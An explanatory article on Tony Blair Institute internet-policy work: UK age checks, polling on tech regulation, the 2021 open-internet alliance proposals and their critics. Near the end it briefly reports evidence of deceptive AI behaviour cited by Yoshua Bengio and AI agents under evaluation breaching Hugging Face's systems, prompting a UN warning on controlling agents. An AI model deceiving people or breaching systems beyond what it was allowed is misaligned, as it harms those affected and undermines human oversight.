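*UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four methods that Ofcom had already identified as suitable for checking that someone is 16. A user can match their face to photo ID, let their bank confirm their age, use a digital identity service, or have software estimate their age from their face, preferably with a second check. The digital identity service is the closest to TBI's model, because it verifies a person once and then confirms their age to other services. But all four methods need some form of photo ID, and Ofcom estimates that about 6% of 16- and 17-year-olds have none.

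Many adults will also need to pass a check. DCMS's *New rules to protect children online* (2026) explains that others will not, because they have held an account for more than 16 years or linked a credit card to it. The checks do not require anyone to post under their real name, so users can remain anonymous to each other. Whether they remain anonymous to the platform depends on the method they use and what data the platform keeps. The bigger difference from TBI's plan is that people who cannot or will not prove their age may lose their accounts, while TBI wanted to keep them online and let other users decide whether to see them.

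### Polling on technology and public services

Digital identity also matters for public services, and digital government was among the subjects on which Beverton-Palmer sought help from Cambridge academics. In November 2020, he and his TBI colleague Chris Yiu wrote about public attitudes to it in *What people really think about tech*, a post discussing a survey by YouGov, TBI and Cambridge researchers.

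For its *Globalism Project 2020* (2020), YouGov surveyed people online in 25 countries between 30 July and 24 August 2020. The samples ranged from 1,001 people in Poland and South Africa to 1,383 in Britain. In seven countries, including India, China and Nigeria, they represented only adults who were online.

The Tony Blair Institute's *The TBI Globalism Study* (2020) reported that more than half of people in Britain wanted some specific regulation of social media, the highest share of any country surveyed. No more than 22% in any country wanted heavy regulation. In Japan, 37% preferred no specific regulation, as did 36% in South Africa.

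Another article in the series, from the Tony Blair Institute, covered public services. In Britain 61% thought large technology companies should have a large or moderate role in improving the health service, but only 41% said the same about pensions. Support was above 75% for every service in most of the emerging and developing countries.

Online voting was less popular than other online services. In Britain, 82% of those who gave a relevant answer would rather renew a passport online, but 43% would rather vote online. That share was 59% in both Japan and Nigeria and 35% in France. Areeq Chowdhury, a campaigner for online voting who wrote the Tony Blair Institute's article on the subject, argued that voters would need a way to check that their vote had been counted.

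Beverton-Palmer and Yiu noticed that support for technology companies having a role in public services was weaker in countries such as Britain and Australia, where demand for regulation was strongest. They suggested that too little regulation might make people less confident in what these companies could contribute elsewhere. On this view, regulation could help the companies by making the public more willing to accept them.

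They offered this only as a possibility, and a comparison between countries cannot establish it. The survey measured how much regulation people wanted, not how much their country had. People who already distrust technology companies may want them to face stricter rules and have a smaller role in hospitals, so weak regulation need not be the cause. In its own article on public services, TBI suggested that people in Britain, the United States and Australia might simply have a less positive view of these companies. It also warned that online surveys may exaggerate enthusiasm for technology in countries where fewer people have internet access.

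National averages also cannot show whether the same people want more regulation and oppose a role for technology companies. YouGov's individual responses could show that, but not which attitude came first. A better test would be to survey the same people before and after a new law took effect, and compare them with similar people in a country whose rules had not changed.

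## Keeping the global internet open

The last of the three ideas Beverton-Palmer is best known for is an alliance of countries to defend the open internet, a single global network on which people and services can connect across borders without political control. It grew out of two publications in 2021. The first was a short paper in June, which he wrote with Andrew Bennett, his colleague at the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), and with Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney of the Progressive Policy Institute. The Progressive Policy Institute credited Watney and Stapp in its newsletter, and it is unknown who wrote which part. The second was TBI's *The Open Internet on the Brink*, an eight-part report published on 30 September. It has no byline, but Beverton-Palmer presented it in public as director of TBI's Internet Policy Unit.

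### The June 2021 paper

In the June paper, the Tony Blair Institute and its partners argued that governments were copying a model of internet control from one another. Some censored websites, some required companies to keep data inside national borders, and some switched the internet off in a crisis. Access Now, a digital rights group, had counted at least 155 internet shutdowns or slowdowns across 29 countries in 2020. Nigeria had just banned Twitter for removing a post by its president. In New Delhi, police had raided Twitter's empty office after the company labelled some of the ruling party's posts as manipulated.

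The trend has continued. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* records 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, about twice the 2020 figure, though better monitoring may explain part of the rise.

The four authors did not want to return to the early, unregulated internet. They accepted that some people had good reasons to demand more control, such as protecting children, and that democracies had left an opening for authoritarian answers by failing to solve these problems. But they wanted countries to agree on rules together because of the "Brussels effect". Companies often apply the strictest large market's rules everywhere, since building a different version of a service for each market is expensive. Without an agreement, the most onerous rules could become the default worldwide.

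Their most expensive proposal was to close the digital divide by 2030, at a cost of about $450 billion. They said rich donor countries could raise this by contributing 0.02% of their national income each year, which looks far too low. The donors' combined income was roughly $50 trillion in 2020, so 0.02% comes to about $10 billion a year, or $90 billion over nine years. Unless private investors or the poorer countries paid the rest, donors would need to contribute about 0.1%. The September report repeats both figures without explaining the gap.

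Some of the new access would come from satellites, which the authors hoped would resist censorship and offer an alternative to networks built by the Chinese company Huawei. Governments now target satellites too. Access Now counted 14 shutdowns of low-orbit satellite services in 2025, up from four the year before.

The authors also wanted more trade and investment in the things that make people use the internet, including payment systems, entertainment and local servers that make websites load faster. They also proposed spending more on the organisations that maintain protocols, the shared technical rules that let, for example, one company's email reach another's customers. They reasoned that "companies have offices that can be raided; protocols don't". A ban like Nigeria's would be harder to enforce because users could move to another service on the same protocol. This would do little against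 a full shutdown, in which a government orders network operators to disconnect everyone.

### What the paper proposed for AI

The AI proposal started from a common belief that China had a structural advantage because its weak privacy protections let developers gather vast amounts of behavioural data to train AI systems. The Tony Blair Institute and its partners wanted democracies to offset this advantage by funding methods that need less real-world data. These included simulation learning, where a system practises in an artificial environment, and one-shot learning, where it learns something new from a single example.

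They also wanted public money for research on fairness, privacy and interpretability (understanding how an AI system produces its results). Developers tend to adopt whatever performs best, and later work builds on that choice, making it hard to reverse. If open-access research could make privacy-preserving and interpretable systems perform well early enough, they might become the standard. An international AI research institute with "ambitious public funding" would lead this work. The September report kept the idea but attached the institute to its proposed alliance of democracies. TBI gave no budget in either version.

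The June paper ended by calling for global frameworks on AI, content moderation and antitrust. Governments, companies and others would agree on good practice, and legislators would then make it compulsory and fund proper enforcement. It argued that global standards would be unenforceable unless the largest companies helped to govern them. It said platforms should be more transparent and treat users more fairly, but did not say what the rules on AI should require.

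The premise about data has held up worst. The large language models that now dominate AI learn mainly from text and code, much of which developers in any country can collect from the web. Records of what citizens buy or where they go are much less useful for training them. Access to advanced chips has been a more obvious constraint on China. In its September report, the Tony Blair Institute had already noted that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, was still planning a generation of chips that TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea were producing at scale.

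The hope for methods that need less data was partly right. A language model can often pick up a task from one example, but only after training on an enormous amount of text. Because the research was meant to be open, Chinese developers could have used it too, so it would not have given democracies a lead, though it might have made surveillance data less valuable.

Interpretability matters at least as much as it did in 2021, but the chance to make it a condition of success has probably passed, because developers have built very capable systems without being able to explain them fully. When the UN's scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report in July 2026, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that AI's capabilities were outpacing scientific understanding, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also pointed to growing evidence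 of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The 2021 proposals did not consider that risk and treated AI mainly as a question of privacy, fairness and competition with China.

### Three tipping points

The September report examined the internet's physical and technical foundations in more detail. Governments can align their regulations later, but changing cables, chip supply chains or technical standards is slow and costly. TBI's first tipping point was that rivalry over these foundations could make the internet's fragmentation permanent. FIPP reported that Beverton-Palmer made the same argument when he presented the report, warning that delay increased the chance of "irreversible damage".

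The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) gave the example of New IP, a proposal from Huawei and its partners to redesign how networks carry data. Networks normally carry data without regard to its content, but TBI warned that New IP could let them inspect that content and trace it through permanent identifiers. China also wanted to move authority over standards from groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which include companies and civil society, to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body where only states vote. The task force had rejected New IP, but China was already testing it at home.

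TBI had a similar worry about undersea cables, which carried about 97% of internet and voice data. If states insisted on using only their own cables, each would have fewer spare routes when a cable broke.

The second tipping point concerned the 3.7 billion people who were not yet online, most of them in low- and middle-income countries. TBI thought that these countries would eventually determine what kind of internet the world had and that China would probably finance their networks.

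The third was that restrictive models were spreading despite their cost. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) cited an estimate that 235 major shutdowns had cost the world economy $15.5 billion since 2019. It also compared countries' scores for internet freedom with an index of the internet's economic impact. No country that scored below 50 for freedom scored above 50 for economic impact, and TBI suggested that freedom might be necessary for a successful internet economy. This is weak evidence because the economic index includes patents, high-tech exports and productivity, which are usually higher in rich countries, and many rich countries are also democracies. TBI itself described China as a possible exception.

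The paper's evidence on violence was more direct. Research on India suggested that internet shutdowns can worsen unrest, though some leaders say they use them to prevent it. Peaceful protest takes more communication and coordination than rioting, so people who cannot communicate may turn to violence.

### The alliance and its incentives

TBI's main recommendation was a Digital Infrastructure and Defence Alliance, which it called a "NATO for the internet". It would begin with the G7 countries, Australia, India and South Korea, and later admit any state willing to commit to liberal internet values.

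The Tony Blair Institute thought countries failed to defend the open internet partly because they feared retaliation. If a chip supplier stopped deliveries to a member of the alliance because that country had opposed the supplier's government in a standards body, another member would help make up the shortage. If a hostile state disrupted a member's network, the others might restore access by satellite. With this protection, members could vote according to their own interests, and countries outside would have a reason to accept the alliance's commitments. The alliance would also coordinate regulation and invest in poorer countries' networks to give those countries an alternative to Chinese finance.

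The promise of chips would be the hardest to keep. TBI acknowledged that supply is fixed in the short run because new factories are slow and expensive to build. An ally could therefore replace the lost chips only by drawing on stockpiles or taking them from other customers. The leading manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which was not one of the ten founding members.

India was another difficulty. TBI expected it to hesitate over commitments to openness, but thought secure chip supplies and its standing as the world's largest democracy would persuade it. Access Now attributed 65 internet shutdowns to Indian authorities in 2025, more than to those of any other country except Myanmar. The report's overview mentions a mechanism to discourage shutdowns, but the detailed recommendation does not explain how it would work. If India kept the guarantee whatever it did after joining, the guarantee would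 give it little reason to stop the shutdowns.

### Technology companies, a new panel and diplomacy

The Tony Blair Institute also recommended that the UN give the most important technology companies "strategic geopolitical status". As a starting point, the institute suggested companies that operated in more than 50 countries, had more than 50 million monthly users if they served consumers, and passed a threshold for revenue or market value.

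These companies would have to join a self-regulatory board with compulsory codes of practice. TBI compared the board to the UK's Advertising Standards Authority, which Sky's 2018 report had also used as a model. Each company would publish an "international policy" explaining, among other things, how it reviewed its work in authoritarian states and how it would invest in moderation in local languages. Better local moderation would give governments less reason to block a service when violence broke out.

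In return, the boards would become observers at the UN, able to attend most meetings but not to vote or propose resolutions. TBI thought companies would welcome the chance to argue for consistent rules and avoid harsher regulation. Smaller countries could question them without paying for a technology ambassador of their own.

TBI also proposed a Multi-Stakeholder Panel on Internet Policy, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. States, companies and civil society groups would belong to the panel, which would warn of threats to the internet and report on whether institutions had carried out promised reforms. This would make it harder for leaders to ignore slow damage or broken promises.

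The remaining recommendation was that governments should make technology part of their foreign policy and train diplomats to negotiate on it. Otherwise a trade ministry might make concessions on chips without noticing the effect on security or technical standards. Beverton-Palmer told FIPP that an integrated strategy would help teams across government identify "capabilities that are missing or will be in demand".

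### The Internet Governance Project's criticism

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, published a scathing response on 1 October 2021. The group called TBI's diagnosis "quite accurate" but thought the remedies would make things worse.

Its basic objection was that TBI wanted to redesign the internet from the top down, when businesses and civil society had led its development, and that an alliance of governments would pull it further into their rivalries. TBI had anticipated part of this objection. It wanted to preserve the existing model for technical standards and asked whether more government involvement might endanger the freedom of technical bodies. But it also wanted at least the G7 countries to have representatives in every standards forum, which would increase the role of governments, as its critics feared.

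The group also doubted that these ten countries were fit to defend the internet. Britain, Australia and Canada were planning new restrictions on online content, France and Germany favoured "digital sovereignty", and India wanted more control over social media. TBI had also criticised democracies for putting their own sovereignty first, but it distinguished between regulating platforms to make them safer and censoring them for political reasons. Its critics largely passed over this distinction. Their claim that South Korea was about as "regulative and nationalistic" as China is also hard to take seriously. The objection to India is stronger, and the alliance's most powerful member is now open to criticism too. The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* lists the United States among seven countries where Access Now recorded a shutdown for the first time that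 year.

Another complaint was that the proposed alliance was really a military one against China. Elsewhere in the report, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) had rejected talk of a new cold war and described China as at once a partner, competitor and adversary. It wanted to cooperate with China on African internet infrastructure and even on technology supply chains. That answers the charge that TBI wanted to isolate China, but it fits awkwardly with an alliance modelled on NATO. Most of the threats the alliance would guard against, such as a foreign state controlling a member's network, point to China.

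The Internet Governance Project described the plan for technology companies as a global cartel of incumbents such as Google and Facebook, with a board that would set international policy. This partly misreads the plan, because TBI wanted each company to write its own policy and suggested opening the board to smaller firms. But TBI also wanted the largest platforms to coordinate their treatment of world leaders' accounts. If they all followed the same policy, a politician banned from one might have no comparable platform to use. The critics were also right to ask about Chinese companies. Some might be large enough to qualify, but they could hardly promote a liberal internet against their government's wishes.

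Finally, the group thought the new panel would duplicate the UN's existing annual forum on internet governance, and asked where its authority would come from. TBI answered that the panel would influence governments through expert evidence, as the IPCC does. It added that the panel might need a larger role if other institutions failed to reform, but did not say who would grant that role.

The critics instead proposed building new institutions from the bottom up, with civil society, engineers and business. They did not explain how these institutions would stop a government from ordering its telecoms companies to shut down the network, the problem TBI began with.

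Beverton-Palmer is not known to have replied directly to the criticism. His July 2022 interview with Synthetic Society covered how cooperation could secure the open internet and whether Twitter should be subsidised, but the episode's description does not mention the criticism.

### Later international efforts

On 28 April 2022 the United States and more than 60 partners launched the Declaration for the Future of the Internet. No known source links it to TBI's proposals, and its approach to membership differed from TBI's. In the Brookings Institution's *The Democratic Future of the Internet* (2022), the White House official Peter Harrell said the organisers wanted to avoid looking like a G7 club. They looked for countries with a history of keeping networks and major platforms switched on, which TBI did not require of its founding members. India did not sign at the launch.

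The declaration is not binding. Tim Wu, another White House official, thought its value lay in giving the world a reference point for how governments should behave. Harrell hoped civil society would help hold members to it. Countries gave up little by joining, but they received no protection in return.

Melanie Garson of TBI criticised this weakness in late 2022, in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2022 Day 3 Lightning Talk #65 Internet Internationalism* (2022). She said the declaration had "no vehicle" for carrying out its promises and gave technology companies no voice. Garson was by then acting director for internet policy, which suggests that Beverton-Palmer had left that post.

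Her colleague Peter Furlong used the war in Ukraine to show why the companies mattered. Two large internet carriers, Lumen and Cogent, cut service in Russia because of how they interpreted American sanctions, while Cloudflare kept its free services running there. The US later exempted internet services from the sanctions. A forum where companies could consult governments might have prevented some of this confusion, but it might also have led every company to withdraw, leaving Russians with less access to the outside world.

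Others doubted that a global open internet was still achievable. In July 2022 a Council on Foreign Relations task force declared that "the era of the global internet is over" (The Washington Times, 2022), but it still recommended a coalition of American allies. An alliance like TBI's could therefore appeal even to people who had given up on a global open internet.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025, resembles the internet panel that TBI proposed, though no known source connects the two. According to the UN panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. TBI would have given seats to states and companies, partly to encourage them to share data.

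Independence from the industry is difficult even without such seats. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of developing countries, notes that four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke also explains that the IPCC would be a poor model for an early-warning system because governments review its drafts and approve its summaries, and each assessment cycle takes six or seven years.

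The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can issue short briefs between its annual reports, and these receive less scientific scrutiny than the reports. It published the first in September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. The brief warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could control more capable agents. TBI wanted its internet panel to give this kind of prompt warning, but a panel that included the companies involved might have found it harder to agree on one.
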